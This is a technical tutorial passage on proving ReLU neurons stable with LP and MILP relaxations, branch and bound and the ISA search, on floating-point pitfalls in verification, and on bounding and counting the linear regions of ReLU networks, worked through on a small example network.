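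When a can take fractional values, the constraints v ≤ u·a and v ≤ z − l·(1 − a) combine into v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the chord from the previous section. The LP therefore encloses each undecided ReLU in the same triangle that backward substitution uses. But backward substitution has to pick one lower line for each neuron, while the LP applies v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z together. For the neuron S from the previous section, slopes of 0 and 1 both failed, and α-CROWN would have to search for one in between. The LP minimises C − 0.5s + 0.7 subject to C ≥ 0 and C ≥ s − 1, and finds the true minimum of 0.2 without that search.

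The LP does no better than backward substitution on Q. Its maximum is 0.3, so Q stays undecided. It reaches this maximum at (1, 0.5), for example. The true outputs of B and C are both 0.5 there, but the LP sets both 0/1 variables to 0.75 and lets both outputs rise to 0.75.

In the test by Plate and colleagues on 1,080 small networks, mentioned in the previous section, switching from intervals to LPs raised the share of neurons proved stable by 5.5 percentage points. They then used an MILP solver to minimise each network's output. The tighter bounds cut solving time by 43% on the networks that the solver finished with both sets of bounds. The number it finished within the 300-second limit rose only from 911 to 912.

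These networks had two inputs and at most 500 hidden neurons, and two-thirds used a ReLU whose output is capped, which already keeps the bounds small. On the 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs, the share of neurons proved stable rose by 7.2 percentage points. Plate and colleagues measured that gain after rescaling the weights, but rescaling does not change which neurons an LP can prove stable.

Each neuron requires two LPs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that this scales badly to deep and large networks. The LPs within one layer are independent, so they can run in parallel, but they can't start until the previous layer's bounds have been computed.

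### When an LP is worth running

Tjeng and colleagues reduce computation by running an LP only when it could change a neuron's status. For each neuron, their procedure computes an upper bound with interval arithmetic and stops if that bound is zero or less. Otherwise it computes a lower bound and stops if that is zero or more. If the neuron is still undecided, the procedure repeats both steps with LPs. It never runs an LP in the first layer, where interval bounds are exact.

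When they removed this shortcut and ran LPs from the start, the average time to compute the bounds for an image rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds, while the time to solve the final problem hardly changed. They also note that other methods can be used between the interval and LP steps; today CROWN is the obvious candidate.

Whether to use MILPs instead of LPs depends on what the bounds are for. Badilla and colleagues computed both kinds of bound for 96 MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per bound. The two were close. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. However, the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. The LP bounds took much less time to compute, and the time was more predictable. Pruning small weights sped up the MILPs more than the LPs.

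Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds to search for misclassified images near a given image. The solver finished the most problems with the MILP bounds. If problems solved to within 1 per cent of the optimum also count, the LP bounds did better overall, and the MILP bounds did better only on the deepest networks. They suggest using bounds that take very little computation in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers.

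The bounds that took the least computation also worked well on shallow networks. They give every neuron in a layer the same range, symmetric around zero, so they cannot prove any neuron stable, and they are much cruder than interval arithmetic. Their good results do not show that proving neurons stable is unimportant in shallow networks, or that interval arithmetic is good enough there.

Plate and colleagues did not try MILPs for tightening bounds, arguing that they soon take more time than they save on the problem that follows. That is a good reason if the bounds are only used to solve one problem. But if we want the list of stable neurons itself, for example to shrink the network, we compute it once and can reuse it as long as the network and the domain stay the same. The extra hours may then be worthwhile, since LPs alone will never settle a neuron like Q.

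### Splitting Q into cases

An MILP solver settles Q by branch and bound. It solves the LP, picks an undecided neuron, and solves two new LPs, one with that neuron off and one with it on. It drops a case as soon as its LP's maximum is zero or less, and splits the remaining cases again.

For Q, it can split on B first. If B is off, B contributes nothing, and C is at most (x1 + x2)/2, which is at most 1. Q's pre-activation is then at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so Q is off in this case and there is no need to split on C.

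If B is on, it equals x1 − x2. The LP still uses the chord for C, so B + C is at most 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. This reaches 1.5 at (1, 0), and the maximum for Q is 0.3 again. The solver has to split on C as well, which leaves three cases in all:

| Case | B + C is at most | Largest pre-activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| B off | (x1 + x2)/2 | −0.2, at (1, 1) |
| B on, C off | x1 − x2 | −0.2, at (1, 0) |
| B on, C on | 2·x1 − 1 | −0.2, wherever x1 = 1 |

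Every case has a maximum below zero, so Q is stably inactive. The search took five LPs: one for the whole square, two after the split on B, and two after the split on C. With k undecided neurons in the earlier layers, there can be up to 2^k cases, so it helps to first settle as many neurons as possible with bounds that are quick to compute.

Q can also be settled without splitting. The four constraints for B use only its pre-activation x1 − x2 and ignore the separate limits on x1 and x2. B is at most 1 − x2 because x1 is at most 1, and C is at most x2. Adding these bounds gives B + C ≤ 1, which proves that Q is off. So relaxing one neuron at a time can be enough for Q after all, if the relaxation keeps the inputs separate.

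Plate and colleagues describe an encoding by Anderson and colleagues that captures all such constraints and gives the tightest possible relaxation of each neuron. It needs extra variables, and in Anderson and colleagues' experiments it gave no significant speed-up over the four constraints above. Other encodings lie between the two in size and tightness.

### One search for all the neurons

Solving two MILPs for each neuron repeats a lot of work, because the constraints are nearly the same every time. Serra and colleagues replaced these problems with a single search, which they call ISA (Identifying Stable Activations). It works as follows:

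1. Run the training set through the network and discard the neurons that show both states. Put the neurons that were never on in one list and the neurons that were never off in another.
2. Write the whole network as one MILP in which the input can be any point in the domain. Give each input a score, which is the number of "never on" neurons it turns on plus the number of "never off" neurons it turns off.
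3. Let the solver maximise the score. Whenever it finds an input that scores above zero, take the neurons responsible off their lists and stop counting them.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no input in the domain scores above zero. The neurons still on the "never on" list are stably inactive, and those on the "never off" list are stably active.

In the worked network, suppose the training set is the single point (0.2, 0.5). A and P are on at this point, so they go on the "never off" list, and B, C, D, Q and R go on the "never on" list. The highest possible score is 3, and the input (0.9, 0.6) reaches it by turning on B, C and R. Removing those three leaves A, P, D and Q, for which the highest score is zero, so A and P are stably active, and D and Q are stably inactive. Two rounds of maximisation settle all seven neurons, while testing them one by one could require solving up to 14 problems.

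A maximum score of zero means that all the remaining neurons are stable. If D could be on for some valid input, that input would be a solution of the MILP with a score of at least 1, so the maximum could not be zero. The same argument applies to every other neuron still on a list.

Each round except the last removes at least one neuron, so a network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds. Serra and colleagues do all the rounds in one run of the solver. They write a callback, which is code that the solver runs every time it finds a solution, and use it to fix the counted variables at zero. Only the last step requires a proof. Until then, any input that scores above zero is useful, even if it isn't the highest-scoring one.

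Solutions of the MILP are easy to find, because running the network on any valid input gives one. Serra and colleagues take inputs from the LPs that the solver already solves during branch and bound. Such an LP may set its 0/1 variables to fractions, but its input is still a valid point of the domain, so running the network on it gives a true solution. They found that these inputs worked better than random ones, probably because the LP already optimizes for a high score.

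ISA may miss a stable neuron whose pre-activation touches zero without crossing it, because the four constraints allow a to be either 0 or 1 when z is zero. B is such a neuron in the box of radius 0.15 around (0.2, 0.5), so the solver may count it as on at the corner where it touches zero and take it off the list. This mistake is harmless because it never makes an unstable neuron look stable.

### How fast it is, and where it stops

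Serra and colleagues compared ISA with their own earlier method, which solved MILPs neuron by neuron. ISA's median speedup was 83 times on MNIST classifiers (81 in their appendix), 183 on CIFAR-10 and 137 on CIFAR-100. The advantage grew with width. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the median speedup was 77 times for layers of 100 neurons, 153 for 200 and 193 for 400.

They ran ISA on an ordinary desktop computer with a three-hour limit, and made the networks larger until most runs of some configuration failed to finish. The table gives their results for MNIST classifiers over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They trained five networks for each strength of ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that tends to make more neurons stable. The averages exclude unfinished runs.

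| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Average time, depending on regularisation | Runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | 200 | 3 to 4 s | none |
| 2 × 200 | 400 | 7 to 14 s | none |
| 2 × 400 | 800 | 15 to about 1,000 s | none |
| 2 × 800 | 1,600 | 38 to about 1,300 s | none listed |
| 3 × 100 | 300 | 4 to about 2,000 s | none |
| 4 × 100 | 400 | 4 to about 3,000 s | up to 2 of 5 |
| 5 × 100 | 500 | thousands of seconds | 3 of 5 at one setting |

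ISA's running time depends more on a network's depth than on its size. It took at most 14 seconds on average for networks with two layers of 200 ReLUs, but up to 3,000 seconds for networks with four layers of 100. One likely reason is that Serra and colleagues took their big-M coefficients from interval arithmetic, whose bounds get much looser with each layer. Starting from CROWN or LP bounds would give a tighter MILP, though they did not test this.

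ISA's running time is also hard to predict. Without regularisation, it took 38 seconds or less on the two-layer networks, which had no removable neurons, so there was little to prove. The slow runs came at intermediate regularisation strengths. At one such strength on CIFAR-100, four of the five networks with two layers of 100 neurons hit the three-hour limit, while the fifth took ten seconds.

Restricting the inputs can make exact methods faster. Digit images are mostly background, so Serra and colleagues also tried requiring the pixel values to add up to between 15 and 320, the range found in the data, instead of between 0 and 784. ISA was faster with this restriction in 69.6 per cent of the cases that finished both ways, and the average time fell by 17.7 per cent. The resulting list of stable neurons holds only for images in that range.

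For networks that ISA cannot handle, we can use a complete verifier, which either proves a property or finds an input that violates it, given enough time. We cut the network off at the neuron we want to classify and treat its pre-activation as the output. The verifier then tries to prove that this output is never positive, or never negative. This reverses the reduction in Zhong and colleagues' hardness argument. It is faster than using a general MILP solver because branch-and-bound verifiers can run partly or entirely on a GPU, which general MILP solvers mostly do not. However, each neuron needs its own search, so it makes sense to first remove as many candidates as possible with sampling and bound propagation.

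### Errors inside the solver

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but MILP solvers compute in floating point and accept small violations of the constraints. A solver typically accepts a value for a 0/1 variable if it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1. If a neuron deep in the network has a loose upper bound of u = 10,000, the constraint v ≤ u·a lets its output v reach 0.1 when a is 0.00001, even though the solver treats the neuron as off. Tight bounds keep this error small.

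Errors of this type add solutions that no input produces, so they can only make the solver miss stable neurons. Rounding is harmful when it makes the solver discard a case that contains a valid input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that MILP solvers may rely on heuristics that make their proofs unreliable, and that in 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in such a solver to mislead a verifier.

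Users can also introduce an error by comparing the wrong number with zero. Solvers usually stop when the best value found and the upper bound are close but not equal. In a maximization, the best value found may be slightly below the true maximum, so the upper bound is the number to compare with zero.

The simplest protection is a margin comfortably larger than the solver's tolerances. For example, we can require the ceiling to be at most −0.0001 rather than zero. Q passes easily, since its maximum is −0.2. A few stable neurons that come very close to zero will stay undecided, but this matters little for most purposes.

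Checking the proof separately gives stronger protection. A branch-and-bound proof is a list of cases, each with a combination of constraints that gives the bound. For Q, the proof is the three-row table above. A short program can verify that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is correct. It can do this in exact arithmetic because floating-point weights are fractions. The check does not rely on the solver being correct, and the solver is a far larger and more complicated program.

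### Errors in the bounds and in the deployed network

Bound propagation also has rounding errors. Outward rounding makes them harmless by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up at each step, so the interval always contains the exact value.

This proof still covers only the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in floating point. Szász and colleagues show how far the two can differ. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but a computer that adds from left to right in single precision gets 0, because single precision cannot represent 2^24 + 1. A neuron that computes this sum minus 0.5 is therefore on in exact arithmetic and off in the deployed network. If the computer adds the terms in the order 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, the neuron is on.

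Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the additions. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks as deployed. Running the verifier in higher precision does not help, because the deployed network still runs in the lower one. They prove that outward rounding covers the deployed result if we know the order of additions that gives the most extreme value. But the order of additions often varies. According to *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural network computations, it can depend on how the software merges and schedules operations.

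An attacker has to design such networks, and ordinary weights rarely produce sums like the one above. However, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, took a pretrained network and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about it. They conclude that a reliable verifier must model the rounding in both the network and the verifier, or allow for it conservatively.

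How much a rounding error matters depends on how we use the list of stable neurons. Suppose rounding leads us to delete a neuron as stably inactive when its output can actually reach 0.000001. Deleting it changes the next layer's inputs by at most that amount times the neuron's outgoing weights, which is unlikely to matter in compression. In verification, the proof must hold for every input, including those an attacker picks, so even a tiny error can make it false.

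One remedy is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to get proofs that hold in practice. Another is to verify the floating-point network itself, which is the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Software that always adds in the same order also helps, but it is slower and takes more engineering work, according to *TAO*.

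### Proofs about the wrong domain

A proof that a neuron is stable holds only for inputs in the domain used in the proof. It is easy to use the wrong domain by accident with image classifiers, because many expect normalised pixels, which have had the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. With the usual MNIST values of about 0.13 and 0.31, pixels between 0 and 1 become numbers between about −0.42 and 2.82. Serra and colleagues adjust the input bounds to match. Leaving the bounds at 0 and 1 gives a list of stable neurons for the wrong set of inputs.

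In the worked network, Q is provably off over the unit square, but it can turn on when just one input is slightly above 1. At (1.2, 0), B is 1.2 and C is 0.2, so Q's pre-activation is 0.2.

Extra constraints can also shrink the domain, as the first section explained. For example, Plate and colleagues mention that LPs can use known limits on the network's output to tighten the bounds. This is valid only when the larger problem imposes those limits.

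### Testing a list of stable neurons

Whatever method produced the list of stable neurons, it is worth testing by running the training data and many random inputs through the network and recording the state of every neuron on the list. A single neuron in the wrong state shows an error in the proof, the domain or the program. The test should use the deployed network, with the same precision and hardware, because a test on another implementation can miss errors that occur only in deployment.

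Passing such a test proves little, as the altered version of Q in the first section showed. A stricter test is to make many small changes to the input where the solver found the neuron's largest pre-activation, or its smallest if the neuron is supposed to be always on. For Q, these inputs lie near the edge x1 = 1, where its pre-activation is closest to zero.

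## Counting linear regions when some neurons are stable

Researchers often measure the complexity of a ReLU network's function by counting the pieces on which it is affine. The exact number is usually too hard to compute, so most work gives an upper bound. A stable neuron adds no boundary between pieces, so each neuron we prove stable can lower the bound.

### How many pieces the first layer can make

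The inputs where a first-layer neuron's pre-activation is zero form a flat surface, its activation hyperplane. When the network has two inputs, the hyperplane is a line.

Thomas Zaslavsky showed in 1975 that n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

(n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose d)

pieces, where "n choose j" is the number of ways to pick j things out of n. For lines in a plane, this is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, so one, two, three and four lines make at most 2, 4, 7 and 11 pieces.

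This follows from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. In the plane, a third line crosses the first two at two points, which cut it into three stretches. Each stretch splits one existing piece in two, so the number of pieces rises from 4 to 7. The same argument works in any dimension, because the older hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces just as they cut the space. The count is below the maximum only if the hyperplanes are in special position, such as when two lines are parallel or three lines meet at one point.

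If there are no more hyperplanes than dimensions, the formula gives 2^n, which allows every on/off combination. This is the usual case for images. MNIST inputs have 784 dimensions, so the bound for a first layer of 100 neurons is 2^100, and each neuron we can leave out halves it.

Only hyperplanes that pass through a domain's interior divide it into linear regions. In the worked network, the lines for A (x1 + x2 = −1) and D (x1 − x2 = 2) miss the unit square, so both neurons are stable. The lines for B and C are the square's diagonals, which cut it into four triangles. Zaslavsky's bound is 11 regions when applied to all four neurons and 4, the actual number, when applied only to the two unstable ones.

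### How later layers cut the pieces again

Within each first-layer region, a second-layer neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so it is zero along at most one hyperplane there. The function differs between regions, so the boundary where it is zero changes direction as it crosses from one region to another. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a boundary a "bent hyperplane".

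R's boundary in the worked network bends twice. It runs from (0.5, 0) to (0.75, 0.25), then up to (0.75, 0.75) and on to (0.5, 1).

The boundary can also have separate parts. Serra and colleagues give an example with a single input x in their 2018 paper on counting regions. Two first-layer neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x), and the next neuron computes ReLU(4a + 2b − 3). Its pre-activation is zero at x = −0.5 and again at x = 0.5, so one neuron cuts the line in two places. This is how deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons.

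The simplest layer-by-layer bound assumes that every hyperplane of a layer cuts every region made by the earlier layers. We then apply Zaslavsky's formula to each layer and multiply the results. For the worked network, the bound falls as we prove more neurons stable:

| What we know about the neurons | Possibly unstable, layer 1 and layer 2 | Bound on activation regions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, counting all on/off combinations | 4 and 3 | 2^7 = 128 |
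| Nothing, counting layer by layer | 4 and 3 | 11 × 7 = 77 |
| Interval arithmetic settles A and D | 2 and 3 | 4 × 7 = 28 |
| Linear relaxation also settles P | 2 and 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| An exact method also settles Q | 2 and 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| True number | 2 and 1 | 7 |

Undecided neurons have to stay in the count, so Q doubles the bound until an exact method proves that it is stable.

### Neurons that are stable within one region

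The bound of 8 is still one too high because R does not cut all four triangles. In the triangle where B and C are both off, R's pre-activation is −0.5 everywhere, so R is stable there, although it is unstable over the whole square. R cuts each of the other three triangles in two, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 regions.

Serra and Ramalingam find some of these cases from the signs of the weights and biases. R has a negative bias, and its only positive weights come from B and C. Outputs of earlier neurons are never negative, so R can be on only if B or C is on. P has a positive bias, and its only negative weight comes from B, so P must be on wherever B is off. They call neurons like R "inactive leaning" and neurons like P "active leaning". The test takes almost no computation, but it misses neurons whose stability depends on the sizes of the weights.

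### Seven activation regions, five linear regions

All seven regions have different activation patterns, but the network does not compute seven different functions on them. On the square, y = x1 + x2 + 1.5 − 2B − 2R, which works out as follows:

| Part of the square | y |
|---|---|
| B off, R off | x1 + x2 + 1.5 |
| B on, R off | −x1 + 3·x2 + 1.5 |
| B off, C on, R on | −x1 − x2 + 4.5 |
| B on, C off, R on | −3·x1 + 5·x2 + 2.5 |
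| B on, C on, R on | −5·x1 + 3·x2 + 4.5 |

C affects the output only through R. Where R is off, switching C on or off changes the activation pattern but not y, so each of the first two rows combines two activation regions into one linear region. The network has seven activation regions and five linear regions on the square.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, so an upper bound on activation regions also holds for linear regions. They also show that for most choices of weights the two numbers are close, because the affine functions on most activation regions differ. The gap grows when an entire layer is off, because earlier layers then cannot affect the output.

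A network whose neurons are all stable has one linear region, but a network with unstable neurons can also have only one, because their nonlinearities can cancel. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z, so a network that computes this difference has two unstable neurons and a single linear region.

The count also depends on how we define a region. Stargalla and colleagues list six definitions in use, two based on activation patterns and four based only on the function the network computes. They order the definitions so that each gives a count at least as large as the next, and show that each count can be strictly larger. On the unit square, both pattern-based definitions give seven regions for the worked network, and all four function-based ones give five.

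The pattern-based definitions differ mainly in whether they count regions with no volume, like the single point in the first section's example. Stargalla and colleagues note that the upper bound in Serra and colleagues' 2018 paper excludes these regions, while the exact count in that 2018 paper includes them. This should rarely matter with trained weights, because such regions arise only by coincidence.

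### Why inactive neurons reduce the bound more

The layer-by-layer product is also often too high because neurons that are off output a constant zero. The next layer then receives fewer varying inputs, so its hyperplanes can create fewer regions.

In the worked network, only A is on in the triangle where B and C are both off. The second layer's only nonzero input there is A = x1 + x2 + 1, so a second-layer neuron can change state only along a line where x1 + x2 is constant. Three such lines are parallel, so they divide the triangle into at most 4 pieces, whereas three lines in general position can make 7. If all first-layer neurons were off in a region, the second layer could not divide it.

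Within a region where k neurons of a layer are on, the layer's outputs vary in at most k independent directions, and later layers cannot recover the lost dimensions. A narrow layer near the input therefore limits every layer after it. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect and account for it in their 2018 bound on the number of regions. Because of this effect, a single layer can make more regions than the same neurons spread over several equal layers if the input has at least as many dimensions as the network has neurons.

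The 2018 bound uses only the layer widths, so it is the same for any two networks of the same shape. Serra and Ramalingam's Theorem 2 also uses the trained weights, through two quantities for each layer l:

- 𝒜_l(k), the most neurons of layer l that can be on in a region where at most k neurons of the previous layer are on
- ℐ_l(k), the most neurons of layer l that can be unstable within such a region

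A stably inactive neuron counts towards neither ℐ nor 𝒜. A stably active neuron counts towards 𝒜, because its output still varies with the input, but not towards ℐ, because its hyperplane does not divide any region. Proving a neuron stably inactive can therefore lower the bound more than proving it stably active.

The proof computes the bound recursively. Let R(l, k, d) be the most pieces into which layers l and later can cut one region, when at most k neurons of layer l − 1 are on and their outputs vary in at most d directions. Then

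R(l, k, d) = sum over j of (ℐ_l(k) choose j) × R(l + 1, 𝒜_l(k) − j, min(𝒜_l(k) − j, d)),

where j runs from 0 to the smaller of ℐ_l(k) and d. After the last layer, R is 1. The calculation starts at the first layer with k and d both equal to the number of inputs.

Here j is the number of neurons that are off. The number of neurons that are on in each piece is unknown, so the proof assumes as many as possible, which keeps the bound valid. It counts one piece with all the unstable neurons on, ℐ pieces with one of them off, and so on until the number of pieces reaches Zaslavsky's total.

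Now take the worked network after interval arithmetic. In the first layer, two neurons are unstable and at most three can be on, since D is always off. In the second layer, up to three may be unstable. The sum has three terms:

- j = 0: one region with three neurons on, which the second layer cuts into at most 7
- j = 1: two regions with two neurons on, each cut into at most 7
- j = 2: one region with one neuron on, cut into at most 4

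The total is 7 + 14 + 4 = 25, compared with 28 for the simple product. If D were always on instead of always off, and the second layer still had three undecided neurons, every first-layer region could have at least two neurons on, and the bound would be 28 again. Both cases have the same number of unstable neurons, and the difference comes only from D's output.

With exact values for both quantities, the theorem gives the true number of linear regions for this network. When only one first-layer neuron is on, it must be A, and R is then off, so ℐ_2(1) = 0. When two or three are on, ℐ_2 is 1. The sum is 2 + 2·2 + 1 = 7.

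The theorem's statement has an index error. It sets k_l = 𝒜_l(k_{l−1}) − j_{l−1}, but the recursion in the proof subtracts the index of the same layer, so it should read k_l = 𝒜_l(k_{l−1}) − j_l. The printed formula needs a j_0 for the first layer, which does not exist. Setting j_0 to zero gives 8 for the worked network instead of 7. The corrected formula also agrees with the 2018 bound when no neuron is stable.

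### How much the tighter bound helped on trained networks

Computing 𝒜 and ℐ exactly would require a search over all regions, so Serra and Ramalingam bound them with the sign rule. For each neuron in one layer, they list the neurons in the next layer that it could make unstable when it is on. Then ℐ is at most the largest number of distinct neurons in any k of these lists combined.

They tested the result on MNIST classifiers with 22 hidden neurons split between two layers, followed by ten output units. For each way of splitting the neurons, they trained ten networks and counted the regions over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the 2018 bound and the true count that the new bound closed.

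| Neurons in the narrower layer | Narrower layer comes first | Narrower layer comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 98.3 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 44.5 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

With 11 neurons in each layer, the improvement was 0.

The sign rule explains the large gains at the top. Suppose a layer has a single neuron with output h ≥ 0. A neuron in the next layer computes w·h + b, which can change sign only if w and b have opposite signs. If w and b have the same sign for five of the ten neurons in the next layer, those five are stable for every input. The 2018 bound allows 11 pieces when the single neuron is on and 1 when it is off. The new bound allows 6 and 1.

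The rule rarely applies in wider layers, because one active neuron with a suitable weight is enough to make a neuron in the next layer possibly unstable. Serra and Ramalingam estimate that if weights and biases are positive about as often as negative, a number of active neurons that grows only logarithmically with the layer's width may be enough to do this to every neuron in the next layer.

The balanced networks probably had almost no neurons stable over the whole domain, since even one would have lowered the bound noticeably. The test therefore shows that the theorem adds little when few neurons are stable. It is weaker evidence about networks trained to have many stable neurons, where both 𝒜 and ℐ would be much smaller.

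*A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks* (Xie, Chen and Li, 2020) improves the 2018 bound without using the weights. The 2018 bound assumes that as many neurons as possible are on in each piece. For example, if four neurons cut a line into five pieces, it assumes that all four are on in one piece and three are on in each of the others. But starting from the piece with all four on, each step to the left or right turns one neuron off, so at best two pieces have three on and two have two on. The pieces with fewer active neurons then limit the next layer more. This improvement and the one from stable neurons use different information, so it should be possible to combine them.

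### Exact counting

With two inputs, we can count the regions directly. Hanin and Rolnick keep a list of regions, add the neurons one at a time from the first layer to the last, and check whether each new neuron cuts each region. A neuron's pre-activation is affine on each region, so its largest and smallest values are at the corners. If the pre-activation has the same sign at every corner, the neuron leaves the region whole, and otherwise it splits the region in two.

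In the worked network, A and D each keep one sign at all four corners of the square, so they cut nothing, while B and C cut the square into four triangles. The corners of these triangles are the four corners of the square and its centre. At these five points, P's pre-activation is always positive and Q's is always negative, so neither cuts a triangle. R's pre-activation is 0.5 at (1, 0) and (1, 1), and −0.5 at the other three points. It is negative at every corner of one triangle, which stays whole, and R cuts each of the other three in two, so there are seven regions in total.

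The procedure also finds the exact range of every neuron, so no solver is needed to tell which neurons are stable. It works in three or more dimensions, but Hanin and Rolnick note that the number of regions grows like the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. For a classifier with 784 inputs, there would be far too many regions to list.

Serra and colleagues count regions with an MILP instead, using one 0/1 variable per neuron as in the previous section. Each activation pattern corresponds to one setting of these variables. The solver normally stops when it finds the best solution, but here it continues through the same search tree to collect every possible setting.

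The MILP may mark a neuron as on when its pre-activation is exactly zero. This is harmless in a search for stable neurons, but it can make the region count too high. In the box of radius 0.15 around (0.2, 0.5), the pre-activations of B and C both reach zero, each at a different corner. Counting every feasible setting would give three patterns there, although neither neuron is ever on and there is only one region. Serra and colleagues add a variable f that cannot exceed the output of any neuron marked as on, and count only the settings for which f can be positive.

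Other algorithms do not use an MILP solver. Some start from one region and cross its boundaries into neighbouring regions until they find no new ones. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) describes how to turn any on/off assignment into the half-spaces that define its region, and how to explore the assignments as a tree.

Stable neurons shorten all of these searches because each has only one state to consider. Stargalla and colleagues point out that we can count activation regions by checking every on/off combination with linear programs. Each neuron we prove stable halves the number of checks.

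Counting linear regions remains hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For networks with three or more hidden layers and n inputs, they also prove that under the function-based definitions it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^n + 1 of the true number. Counting can be hard even when a network has relatively few regions, as some networks in their proofs do.

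### Approximate counting with parity constraints

If we only need a rough count, we can estimate how many times we can halve the set of patterns before none are left. Serra and Ramalingam do this with random parity constraints, each of which picks a few 0/1 variables and requires an odd number of them to be 1. On average, such a constraint removes about half the patterns. If at least one pattern usually survives r constraints, there are probably at least about 2^r patterns.

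The worked network has seven patterns, written as the states of B, C and R: 000, 100, 010, 110, 101, 011 and 111. If we require exactly one of B and R to be on, 100, 110 and 011 remain. Also requiring exactly one of C and R to be on leaves only 110. If we then require exactly one of B and C to be on, no patterns remain. It took three constraints to eliminate every pattern, which fits a count between 4 and 8. One run could easily be misleading, so the method repeats the procedure with new random constraints.

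The MIPBound algorithm adds the constraints while the solver is running. Whenever the solver finds a pattern, a callback adds random constraints until one removes that pattern, so a single run tests every possible number of constraints. MIPBound then takes the share of runs in which some pattern remained after a given number of constraints and converts it into a lower bound with a stated probability. By its formula, if a pattern remains in every run, 28 runs are enough for a probability above 99.5 per cent.

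Constraints on more variables give better bounds, but a constraint on k variables needs 2^(k−1) inequalities. Serra and Ramalingam tested constraints on 2 to 5 variables. The lower bounds differed in value but varied in much the same way across network shapes, so 2-variable constraints may be enough to rank networks. MIPBound was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions, but exact counting could be faster on networks with fewer than about 4,000 regions.

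It makes sense to remove the stable neurons before sampling. Their variables never change, so a parity constraint on two of them removes either every pattern or none.

### Typical numbers of regions

Upper bounds describe the most regions that a network of a given shape could have, or could have given its stable neurons. Trained networks usually have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for random weights and biases, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

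(T × number of neurons)^n / n!,

where n is the input dimension and the network has at least n neurons. The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' pre-activations are and on how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula except through its effect on T.

The case of a single input shows why. A region ends where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. For one neuron to create many regions, its pre-activation has to go up and down many times and its bias has to lie within the range of those swings. Steep or carefully coordinated weights could do this, but random weights are unlikely to. A stable neuron creates no boundaries because its pre-activation never crosses zero.

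They estimate that a network with N neurons has N²/2 regions over a plane. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task that should benefit from many regions. The estimate for these networks is 96²/2 = 4,608, and the counts stayed within a small constant factor of it during training. The layer-by-layer product for the same networks is 529³, or about 148 million.

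The largest possible number of regions along a straight line is the product of (width + 1) over the layers, provided that each layer has at least three neurons. For three layers of 32 neurons, that is 35,937. Hanin and Rolnick estimate about 96, or one per neuron, and their counts along lines through MNIST images stayed close to one per neuron even when they randomised some of the labels. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) compares exact counts along lines in networks of 160 to 384 hidden neurons with the same maximum, which is about 39 million for its networks with five layers of 32 neurons.

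The theorem assumes that gradients and biases stay moderate. Training could break that assumption, but the experiments suggest that it usually does not, at least for small fully connected networks. The training method still affects the number of linear regions. In the 2025 study by Plate and colleagues, stronger ℓ1 regularisation led to fewer regions and more stable neurons, while dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to more regions.

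For image inputs, removing one stable neuron can halve the worst-case bound on the number of regions. Under the average-case estimate of N²/2, going from 96 neurons to 95 lowers the number by about 2 per cent. A large drop in the bound may therefore reflect a small drop in the real number of regions.

Even the true number of linear regions can overstate how much a function bends. Gamba and others (2022), cited by Plate and colleagues (2026), found that many neighbouring regions have similar affine functions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proposes measuring the average density of region boundaries over a data set, which gives more weight to areas where the data lie.

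### Regions around a single input

The number of linear regions near a given input depends almost entirely on which neurons are stable there. In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) consider the ball of inputs within a distance r of a given input. They compute how far each neuron's pre-activation can move from its value at the centre. If it cannot reach zero, the neuron is stable in the ball. If m neurons are not shown to be stable, the ball meets at most 2^m regions. When m is zero, the network is affine on the whole ball, so the bound is exact.

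In the worked network, the lines of B and C are both about 0.21 from the point (0.2, 0.5). Within a distance of 0.2 of that point, every neuron is stable and there is one region. Within 0.25, B and C are unstable, so the bound on the number of regions is 4. The true number is 3, because the points where B and C are both on lie beyond the centre of the square, which is 0.3 away.

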